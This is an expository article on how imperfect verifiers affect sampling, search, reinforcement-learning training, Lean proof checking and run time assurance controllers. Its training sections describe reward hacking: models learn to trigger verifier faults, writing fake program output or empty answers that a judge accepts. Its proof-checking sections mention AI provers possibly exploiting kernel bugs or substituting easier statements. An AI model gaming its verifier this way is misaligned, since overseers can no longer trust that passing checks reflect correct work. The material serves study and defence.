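Many verifiers give a score, so a team can require a higher one before accepting an answer. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this helps. As the threshold rises, the verifier accepts fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the final accuracy depends on the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones. If that ratio levels off at 30, accuracy on a question the model gets right 20 percent of the time (p = 0.20) cannot exceed 88 percent. Generating many answers and returning the one with the highest score leads to the same limit.

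Two verifiers with the same AUROC can differ in this limit. For example, a verifier that gives a high score to 72 percent of right answers and 12 percent of wrong ones, and a low score to the rest, has an AUROC of 0.80. So does one that gives the high score to 60 percent of right answers and no wrong ones. With p = 0.20, generating two answers and keeping the better-scoring one raises accuracy to about 30 percent with either verifier. But sampling until an answer gets the high score raises it to 60 percent with the first and 100 percent with the second.

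Dorner and colleagues saw a milder version of this with real models. On GSM8K, a verifier with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion when the system sampled few answers, but worse when it sampled more. They also prove that results with few samples generally cannot predict results with many. A team that plans to sample heavily has to look at the wrong answers that its verifier scores highest, and an ordinary test set may contain few of them.

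### When the verifier selects at every step

Sampling complete solutions wastes effort on those that go wrong early. In verifier-guided search, the model proposes several continuations at each step, the verifier ranks them, and the search extends only the best few. This multiplies the number of selections and makes false rejections dangerous again, because once the search has dropped every partial solution that could have led to the right answer, later checks can't recover one. If each of 20 selections has a 3 percent chance of dropping the last such partial solution, the search will fail this way 46 percent of the time.

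Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifier-guided search with repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models. On GSM8K, search guided by a step-by-step verifier led by more than 20 points with one complete solution per problem. It was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions.

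In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches analysed, the model had produced a usable partial solution but the verifier had ranked it too low. With a second kind of verifier, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, search trailed repeated sampling at 32 solutions by 3 points on the easiest competition problems and 24 on the hardest. The gap reached 33 points when the training data left out problems of the hardest level. These comparisons somewhat overstate the advantage of repeated sampling because they count a problem as solved if any of the solutions is right, while a real system still has to find the right one among the 32.

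Step-by-step scores can distort the output even when they eliminate no good path. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which every string of the letters a and b is valid, and the aim is to sample all of them equally often. If the verifier overrates any text ending in a by 10 percent, a system that picks one letter at a time chooses a about 52.4 percent of the time. This bias is hard to notice in a short string, but a string of 10,000 letters would contain about 5,238 a's, while fair sampling would almost never produce more than 5,150.

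Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy lets the search undo its last step at random. The higher the verifier's score for the current text, relative to the scores of its possible continuations, the more likely the search is to step back. The search visits overrated text more often, but it also steps back from that text more often, and the two effects cancel. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the finished texts come as close as desired to the correct distribution if the intermediate scores are off by no more than a fixed factor and the final check is exact.

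Backtracking can't repair a blind spot in the final check. Without an exact final check, it guarantees only that errors in the intermediate scores don't build up with length. When a model wrote test cases for a Python function, backtracking matched the correct distribution of lengths better than ordinary step-by-step selection, but other measures barely differed. The main version of backtracking needs about eight times as much work for a text twice as long.

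### What random errors do to training

Training makes the effect of selection permanent. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, a verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

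which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of wrong answers, w, changes over time in a simplified model of this training:

rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. All the factors except J are positive, so wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. If J is zero, there is no steady change. A verifier whose two error rates are both 30 percent has a J of 0.4, so in this model training takes longer than with a perfect verifier but reaches the same accuracy. In experiments with a small model on Python tasks, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

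This seems to contradict the ceiling on sampling, particularly because the two procedures are linked. Dorner and colleagues prove that as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero, the best model that training can reach produces the same mix of answers as sampling until the verifier accepts one.

The two results assume different kinds of error. Rad and colleagues assume random errors, so a wrong answer that passes once may fail the next time and earns less than a right answer in the long run. The other proof assumes that the verdict on a given answer never changes, so a wrong answer that passes earns as much as a right one. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent accuracy and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. In theory, training would end at 100 percent accuracy if the wrong acceptances are random and at 83 percent if they always fall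 on the same answers.

Real training tolerates random errors fairly well, but not as well as the theory implies. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B climbed from 5 to 72 percent on MATH-500 even when rewards were reversed on 40 percent of questions, compared with 76 percent when all rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, although J was still 0.4. The theory also leaves out limits on training time and any penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, either of which can turn a delay into a lasting loss.

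### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Verifiers' errors usually follow patterns. A matching rule rejects certain formats every time, and a judge may favour certain phrases. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of such patterns by adding artificial faults to a perfect verifier. Two models learned to add and subtract decimal numbers, starting from accuracies of 21 and 16 percent. The table gives their accuracy after training.

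| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
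| Accepts anything containing a word linked to program code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last two faults each reward a word that has nothing to do with whether the sum is right, but their effects differed because training reinforced the whole habit that came with the word. When the models used the polite word, they still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With the other word, they stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

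To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues repeated the training with about 60 different three-word phrases. They first measured whether the untrained model's answers containing each phrase were better or worse than average, and by how much. Rewarding a common phrase that went with worse answers led to collapse. Rewarding a phrase that went with better answers usually led to a plateau, where accuracy stopped improving too early. Rare phrases that went with worse answers did little harm because they disappeared during training.

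J does not predict these outcomes, because the false acceptance rate changes as the model learns. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate rose to almost 100 percent within about 50 training steps. By then almost every answer earned a reward, so J was close to zero and the model had little to learn from. A lower initial rate does not ensure a better model either. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right value made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models, probably because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

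Systematic false rejections were much less harmful than false acceptances. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so the Qwen model switched to Chinese. The verifier then judged its answers correctly, and its accuracy caught up. False rejections do less harm because a model can escape them by changing how it answers, while false acceptances reward it for continuing to answer the same way. Changing how it answers does not help if the verifier rejects every answer to a class of questions, since the model then receives no useful signal on that class.

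The faults were artificial and the task was narrow, although a 32-billion-parameter model behaved the same way. Natural faults can have similar effects. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten training runs against one language-model judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some natural errors are systematic but do no measurable damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of the same small coding model on 250 MBPP tasks. Rewards came from the original tests, about three per task, for one version and from about 105 additional tests per task for the other. Everything else was the same, and each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

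The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the other model, with a 90 percent interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Results were similar for two other small models. Even so, about half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs.

The share of wrong programs that earned rewards stayed at the same level from the first few steps onward. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output. Training therefore seems to have rewarded mistakes the models were already making without teaching them to make more.

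A likely reason is that each leak was specific to one task. An incorrect program that passes the tests for sorting a list earns no reward on the next task, whereas the rewarded words in the arithmetic experiment worked on every question. A larger model or a longer training run might find a pattern that works across many test suites. Zhang tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and makes no claim about larger ones.

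### Using a weak verdict as a vote

Imperfect verifiers are often much better than none. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both of the verifier's error rates while training a model to write programs. The highest average test score during training was 0.892 with both rates at 5 percent and 0.869 with both at 30 percent. Each score is the peak of a single run, so small differences mean little, and the paper warns against concluding from them that one kind of error is generally worse.

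A verifier can help even when most of the answers it accepts are wrong. This matters most when a model trains on questions without known answers. In one common method, the model answers each question many times, and training treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. If that answer is wrong, the model learns to give it more often in the next round. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most frequent answer was wrong on 26 percent of MATH-500 questions and 73 percent of questions from AIME 2024, a harder competition.

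*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifier that turns each solution into a short program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that answer counts for more in the vote. Answers that fail the check still count once. An invented example with 64 attempts at each of two questions shows how this can work.

| | Question 1: attempts | Question 1: accepted | Question 2: attempts | Question 2: accepted |
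|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 24 | 3 | 22 | 9 |
| Most common wrong answer | 20 | 4 | 26 | 2 |
| Other wrong answers, all different | 20 | 6 | 16 | 8 |

Only 12 of the 32 accepted attempts (37.5 percent) are right. A plain vote gets only the first question right. A hard filter, which counts only accepted attempts, gets only the second right and misses the first by 4 votes to 3. If accepted attempts count double, the right answer wins both times, by 27 to 24 and by 31 to 28. Unlike the hard filter, this weighting still counts correct attempts that the verifier failed to confirm. Many of the false acceptances don't change the result because they are scattered across answers that could never win the vote.

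In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, between 25 and 39 percent of accepted answers were right. Giving accepted answers extra weight beat plain majority voting for all five models on all three sets of mathematics problems, while using the same verdicts as a hard filter made results worse. The average gain from weighting was between 1.5 and 2.9 points per model. Several of the 15 gains were smaller than the variation between runs, but all 15 comparisons favored weighting.

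The right amount of extra weight depends on the verifier. A very large weight turns the vote back into a hard filter. If the verifier tends to accept the wrong answer the model tends to give, even a small extra weight will strengthen the mistake.

### Which remedies fit which errors

A second checker can review either rejections or acceptances, and the better choice depends on how the system uses the verdicts. In training with a matching rule, it usually reviews rejections, because such rules make most of their mistakes there. Gupta and Joshi report that the small model built for this purpose in the *TinyV* study added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step take 6 percent longer, but nobody published the model's false acceptance rate.

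That missing number matters. Suppose the rule accepts 1 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones, and the second checker accepts 90 percent of the right answers that the rule rejects. This raises J by 0.09, but the gain disappears if the second checker also accepts about 9 percent of the wrong answers it reviews. Many language-model judges accept far more than that. Worse, a model in training might learn to trigger the second checker's errors. Huang and colleagues used a similar arrangement, and training went wrong with one judge that they had tuned to be more accurate.

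When a system samples until the verifier accepts an answer, the second checker should review the accepted answers. In the hard example with p = 0.02, a second check that catches 80 percent of the remaining wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones raises the ceiling from 29 to 65 percent. *T1* (2025) proves, for a simple case with two possible answers, that a verifier that catches more wrong answers improves the results of picking the best-scoring answer. The second checker must have different blind spots from the first, or it will pass the same errors.

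Occasional use of a trusted verifier can prevent some training failures. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on every tenth step, the models that would have plateaued were only delayed. The models that would have collapsed needed the perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases they kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded, but they learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and provided no training signal, so nearly all the useful learning came from the steps with the trusted one.

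Checking only the answer that training is about to reinforce may take fewer resources than checking half of all steps. *JURY-RL* (2026) does this by sending a model's majority answer to a system built around a proof checker. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, obtaining correct answers for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when those problems were chosen carefully, but not when they were chosen at random.

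Repairing the verifier removes the error at its source. To find leaks before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and compared their results on the original and additional tests. Tasks with more leaks in this sample also had more wrongly rewarded programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. In that experiment, better tests made the training reward more accurate but hardly improved the model. The case for repair is therefore stronger when people also use the tests to decide which programs to release.

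Repairs to a language-model judge are less complete. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that its developers retrained on inputs known to fool it. The retraining cut the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A later search found new inputs that the retrained judge and others like it wrongly accepted between 9 and 31 percent of the time.

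Since new blind spots can appear after a repair, a team needs to keep checking a sample of rewarded answers another way while training continues. The team can't detect these errors from the training reward alone. In one run that used majority votes as rewards, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, even as the average reward kept rising.

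## Does a machine-checked proof settle the matter?

The case for an automatic override is strongest for a proof checker, because it almost never accepts an invalid proof. But it checks the proof only against a formal statement, and if that statement is the wrong one, a valid proof can mislead people as badly as any other false acceptance.

### What the kernel checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and language models write mathematical statements and proofs. Most proofs use tactics, which are programs that fill in the steps. The tactics must produce a complete formal proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference against a fixed set of rules. The result doesn't depend on how plausible the theorem seems or who wrote the proof.

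Take the curve problem again, where the right answer was 17 and the model's was 18. Part of the claim is that, for every real number x,

x² + (½x² − 9)² ≥ 17

The proof has two steps. The first rewrites the left side as (½x² − 8)² + 17, and the second uses the fact that a square is never negative. If the first step had 7 instead of 8, the kernel would reject the proof, even though the inequality is true.

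The inequality is only half of the claim. For 17 to be the minimum, some point on the curve must also have a squared distance of exactly 17, as (4, −1) does. Suppose a system translated "the answer is a" as "every squared distance is at least a". It would still reject 18, because the statement for 18 is false and has no proof. But the kernel would accept valid proofs for 16, 10 and 0 as well as for 17.

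A rejection is much weaker evidence than an acceptance, because it means that one proof fails and the claim may have another. The kernel's rejection is therefore enough to rule out a proof, but ruling out the claim requires an accepted proof that it is false.

Many correct results have no Lean proof because writing one takes so much work. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example from a classic theorem about randomised algorithms. One step needs n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1. When k is 2 and n is 3, the product is 9/8, so Lean requires a separate argument for short inputs, which authors skip on paper. Showing that a few simple operations together take only polynomial time is even more tedious. Fortnow had thought this too obvious to mention in an earlier account of the proof.

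### A proof against a widely used assumption

In October 2026, a checked proof overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in complexity theory. Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps for formulas with n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero.

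Fortnow explains the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 raised to a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

The ratio of this exponent to n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c > 0, and the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis had been plausible because no one had found such an algorithm in twenty-seven years, but a valid proof overrides that evidence.

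The result had support beyond the Lean check. Anthropic released its own proof, and two researchers soon posted simpler ones. Fortnow had not checked the proof himself but considered it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. OpenAI arranged for three complexity theorists, including the two who had proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study the proof.

The Lean proof supports the refutation but not the paper's exact running time, because its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's. Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but they may still be true. The algorithm also offers nothing new for some other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. Even for 3-SAT, the gain grows very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant set to 1, the exponent is still about 97 percent of n at a million variables.

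### Can the kernel be wrong?

The kernel is also software, and in 2026 researchers found bugs in it that could let it accept invalid proofs. Lean's creator attributes such discoveries to AI agents, which are very good at finding vulnerabilities (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The main remedy is to check each proof with several kernels, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command runs them all.

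One of these, con-leche, has its own machine-checked proof of consistency. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Claude models wrote the kernel and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still introduce errors, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust. The two versions share an algorithm, so they would not count as independent judges in the earlier sense, but the consistency proof covers that algorithm.

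*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Some people had worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

Failures in the software around the kernel have already affected published results. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug that made older versions of Lean report success for theorems the kernel had never checked. At least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 benefited from it. The Lean community's checklist for anyone announcing a proof, *Did you prove it?*, therefore covers whether the build includes the file with the main theorem. It also covers whether the proof uses only Lean's standard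 axioms, since anyone can add an axiom and then cite it as if it were a theorem.

Running the check can itself be difficult. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and confirming that the proof compiled took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

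### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Once several kernels have accepted a proof, most of the remaining doubt is about whether the formal statement matches the original claim. Suppose, for illustration, that a surprising claim has a 1 in 100 chance of being true, and that half of all true claims of this kind get an accepted proof. If only one false claim in a million also gets one, an accepted proof raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:99 to about 5,000:1. If one false claim in 100 gets one because its formal statement doesn't match it, the odds rise only to about 1:2, even though the kernel is just as reliable.

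FormalMath, a benchmark for theorem-proving models, contains a small real example. The informal problem concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, …. For every positive integer n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2^n. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The sequence starts 2, 2, 6, 12, and the fourth term is divisible by 4.

The Lean version leaves out the word "positive", so the assumption must also hold for n = 0. Lean's library gives 0 an empty list of divisors, so the sum is 0, while 2^0 is 1. The assumption therefore requires 0 to equal 1, and no sequence satisfies it. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the kernel would accept a short proof that n divides a_n. It would also accept a proof from the same assumption that n does not divide a_n, so neither proof would establish anything about the sequence.

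The same oversight can also make a theorem false instead of trivial. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b and c can be any natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false and has no proof. Here zero adds a case that the proof must cover, whereas in the sequence problem it made the theorem trivial by making the assumption impossible to satisfy.

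A proof checker that overrides the model causes false acceptances when the statement it checks is too weak. It also causes false rejections when a statement can't be proved and the system treats the lack of a proof as a veto.

### What the October 2026 papers show

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction that failed as a result.

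According to Xena, none of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code, so this was not a failure of proof checking. It isn't strong evidence in favour of checking either. The three withdrawals trace back to one error, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. About 45 percent of the 722 papers had Lean code, so a single error placed at random would fall among the unchecked papers about 55 percent of the time.

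A missing Lean proof was also not evidence that a paper was wrong. Of the three computer science results that Fortnow picked out in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), two had Lean proofs from the start. The third, which showed that randomness adds no power to algorithms with very little memory, got one later.

The presence of Lean code could also be misleading. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 (13 percent) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader, or a program that looks only for a successful check, could treat the whole paper as verified.

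### An audit of formal statements

Benchmarks provide more evidence about faulty statements, because they pair thousands of formal statements with the informal problems they are supposed to express. Gupta and Joshi cite the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues as evidence that proof checking has its own verifier errors. The audit covered 13 published versions of five benchmarks. It used programs to look for contradictory assumptions, try small numbers as counterexamples and flag risky expressions, such as subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0.

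That rule would make the inequality in the curve problem false if someone declared x a natural number instead of a real number. At x = 0, ½x² − 9 would equal 0 instead of −9, so the squared distance would be 0.

The programs reported 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically proven faults. Neither number is an error rate, because most of the findings are warnings that a person still has to assess, one statement can trigger several, and seven of the 13 versions are variants of the same benchmark, miniF2F. Half of the proven faults, 199, are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench, and a model can "prove" an axiom by citing it.

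Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one model solved three and the other solved two, so the faults had slightly lowered their scores. Statements that were too weak had raised scores instead. The models' success rates fell on a corrected version of the benchmark ProofNet. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can therefore produce a believable score even when many of its individual verdicts mean little.

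### When a model writes the formal statement

A system that checks ordinary answers needs a formal statement for each one, which a language model usually has to write. *JURY-RL*, a training method, uses a language model to translate the question and the most frequent answer into Lean, a proof checker, and then searches for a proof. If Lean accepts one, training rewards every attempt that gave that answer.

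Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5 percent for this pipeline, so 15.5 percent of the answers it accepted were marked wrong. Kernel bugs are far too rare to explain this. Unless many of the reference answers were wrong, the main cause must be formal statements that didn't match the questions.

That makes an acceptance fairly weak evidence. If 60 percent of the majority answers were right before the check, a precision of 84.5 percent means an acceptance multiplied the odds of a right answer by only 3.6. For the error-prone language model judge on MATH-500 described earlier, the figure is 2.5. An automatic translation step can therefore remove most of the kernel's advantage.

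When the search finds no proof, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or the search may have failed. *JURY-RL* then lowers the reward for the majority answer and raises it for the others, favouring those that several attempts share. Suppose five of eight attempts give answer A, two give B and one gives C. With the penalty setting at 1, each A attempt earns −0.23, each B attempt 0.49 and the C attempt 0.18. The rewards add up to zero, which keeps training stable, but the method penalises a correct majority answer whenever the translation fails.

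The method still worked well in training. In Gupta and Joshi's example, a model trained with the proof gate averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for the same model trained with true answers, and the results for two other models were similar. One likely reason is that each error affects only a single question, as with the leaky unit tests in the previous section. Training can average out occasional wrong acceptances, but someone who relies on a particular accepted answer still risks relying on a wrong one.

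### Who decides what

The kernel's verdict should decide whether a proof establishes its formal statement. If a general model or a mathematician finds the result incredible, that is a good reason to reread the statement, but not to overrule the kernel. Deciding whether the statement is the intended one still requires general judgment. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes the same distinction.

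The manual also explains how to separate the two questions. Someone trustworthy writes a file that contains the statement without a proof, and the prover, whether human or AI, submits a separate file with the proof. A program called comparator checks that both files contain the same statement and definitions, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept it. The manual recommends this procedure for any proof that might be deceptive, including all unreviewed AI-written proofs. The procedure prevents the prover from quietly replacing the statement with an easier one, but it doesn't detect mistakes in the trusted file.

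The best person to check that file is a mathematician who knows both the subject and Lean. Short statements are usually easy to check, and the Xena blogger expects any such reader to notice the zero in the faulty version of Fermat's theorem. Longer statements are a serious problem. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. The blogger had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them.

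In that case, the proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. The theorem lists every finite simple group. If a wrong definition had dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem weaker, and Axiom could still have proved it.

People checking a formal statement can test it as well as read it. They can look for one example that satisfies all the assumptions, which would have exposed the fault in the sequence problem. They can try small values, including zero, and prove that a new definition includes the cases it should and excludes those it shouldn't. Two people can also write the statement independently and use Lean to prove the two versions equivalent. A surprisingly short proof is also a warning sign. An AI system called Aristotle solved a weaker version of a problem than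 the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the system found a trivial proof.

Language models can help experts decide which statements to read first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to look for six kinds of mismatch in 92 problems, many with known errors. GPT-5.2, now an old model, found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. Such warnings can direct an expert's attention, but they aren't enough to reject a statement.

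Experts also make mistakes in this kind of review. The audit criticises the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which it calls essential to the result. But the result holds in any dimension given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. A Lean proof of the statement without the condition would show that the condition isn't needed, but a person would still have to decide whether leaving it out is a fair translation of the exercise.

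## When should a verifier take control without waiting for agreement?

Mathematicians can take months to decide whether a formal statement is the right one, but a pilot or a self-driving vehicle may have only seconds, and a wrong action may be impossible to undo. For such cases, control engineers build systems in which a narrow verifier takes over without consulting the general controller again. They call this run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces it in detail. The verifier checks whether there would still be time to recover if the controller's decision turned out to be wrong, rather than whether the decision is right.

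### The last moment for recovery

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed. It has a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a rule for switching between them. The simple controller doesn't have to do the capable one's job, so a delivery robot's backup only needs to be able to stop the robot.

The switch to the simple controller has to happen while the vehicle is still in a state from which that controller can recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

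A small rover in Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, shows how to find that moment. A neural network steers the rover between obstacles, and the backup begins by braking as hard as it can. The rover's top speed v is 0.8 metres per second and its maximum deceleration a is 1.6 metres per second squared, so its braking distance is

v²/(2a) = 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.20 metres

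The design also requires 0.20 metres of clearance once the rover has stopped, plus 0.01 metres for parts of an obstacle that its sensors may miss. The backup must therefore start braking while the sensors still show at least 0.41 metres. The system makes a decision only every 0.1 seconds, and the rover covers 0.08 metres between decisions at full speed. If it is heading straight for an obstacle at that speed, the backup must take over once the reading falls below 0.49 metres. At twice the speed, the braking distance would be four times as long and the takeover point would be 1.17 metres.

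The guarantee depends on the accuracy of these figures. On a slippery floor that halved the deceleration, the rover would need 0.40 metres to stop. If the backup took over at 0.41 metres, the rover would use up all the clearance.

The rule does not depend on how the neural network chose its command. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers needn't repeat it when that controller changes. A stronger controller also can't make a braking distance look shorter than it is, whereas the language-model judges described earlier accept more wrong answers when a stronger model writes them.

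### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the main controller. This is safe but usually ends the mission. If the main controller instead regains control as soon as the danger has passed, the rover could slow slightly, speed up again and trigger another takeover a moment later.

Phan and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. The rover's neural network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Even at full speed, the network can then make several more decisions before the backup would have to step in. For other systems, they simulate what the network would do next and return control only if the simulation contains no new takeover.

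A network that gets control back may make the same mistake again, so Phan and colleagues also retrain it while the backup is driving. The network keeps proposing commands, which the rover doesn't carry out, and training penalises any that would have made recovery impossible. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. In tests without a backup from 1,000 starting positions, the number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 before retraining to 8 afterwards, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

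The penalty was essential. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem, one method replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained the network on the replacement. These networks proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own unrecoverable commands proposed none. A system that corrects a model's errors without penalizing them, then trains the model on the corrections, may leave it as unsafe as before.

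An insulin pump is a harder case than a rover because the backup can't undo an overdose; it can only switch the pump off. The check therefore has to run before each dose. It simulates whether the patient's blood glucose would stay above the danger level if the pump were switched off after that dose. For tests on a simulated patient, the researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600, because retraining had removed the fault. Switching the pump off is a safe response to too much insulin, but only for a while, because a patient with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long.

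### When the backup is also unverified

Proving that a backup is safe can be difficult for fast or complicated machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by checking individual plans. At each step, the main controller proposes a command and the backup adds a plan for staying safe after it. A checker simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe forever, for example by ending with a car parked at the roadside, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest. If not, or if the check takes too long, it continues with the last plan that passed.

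This works even if both controllers are faulty, because the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a checker that rejects every new plan is also safe, which is the problem Ligatti and colleagues described for program monitors. In one demonstration, neural networks steered 15 simulated F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks had full control, and none came within 1,500 feet of another when the checker was running.

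Engineers have applied similar designs to other learned controllers. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested one on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network. The grid stayed within its safety limits even when an attacker tampered with the neural controller's inputs, and the backup took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for machines that use large general models, with a safety mechanism that controls whether the learned controller's suggestions may be carried out in the physical world.

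### The F-16 that pulled itself up

The US Air Force uses run time assurance with a human as the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

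Auto GCAS constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path, with a safety buffer, touches the ground, the system starts the recovery, which is always a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the system's three requirements in order of priority:

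1. Do no harm. The system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation without interruption.
3. Prevent collisions.

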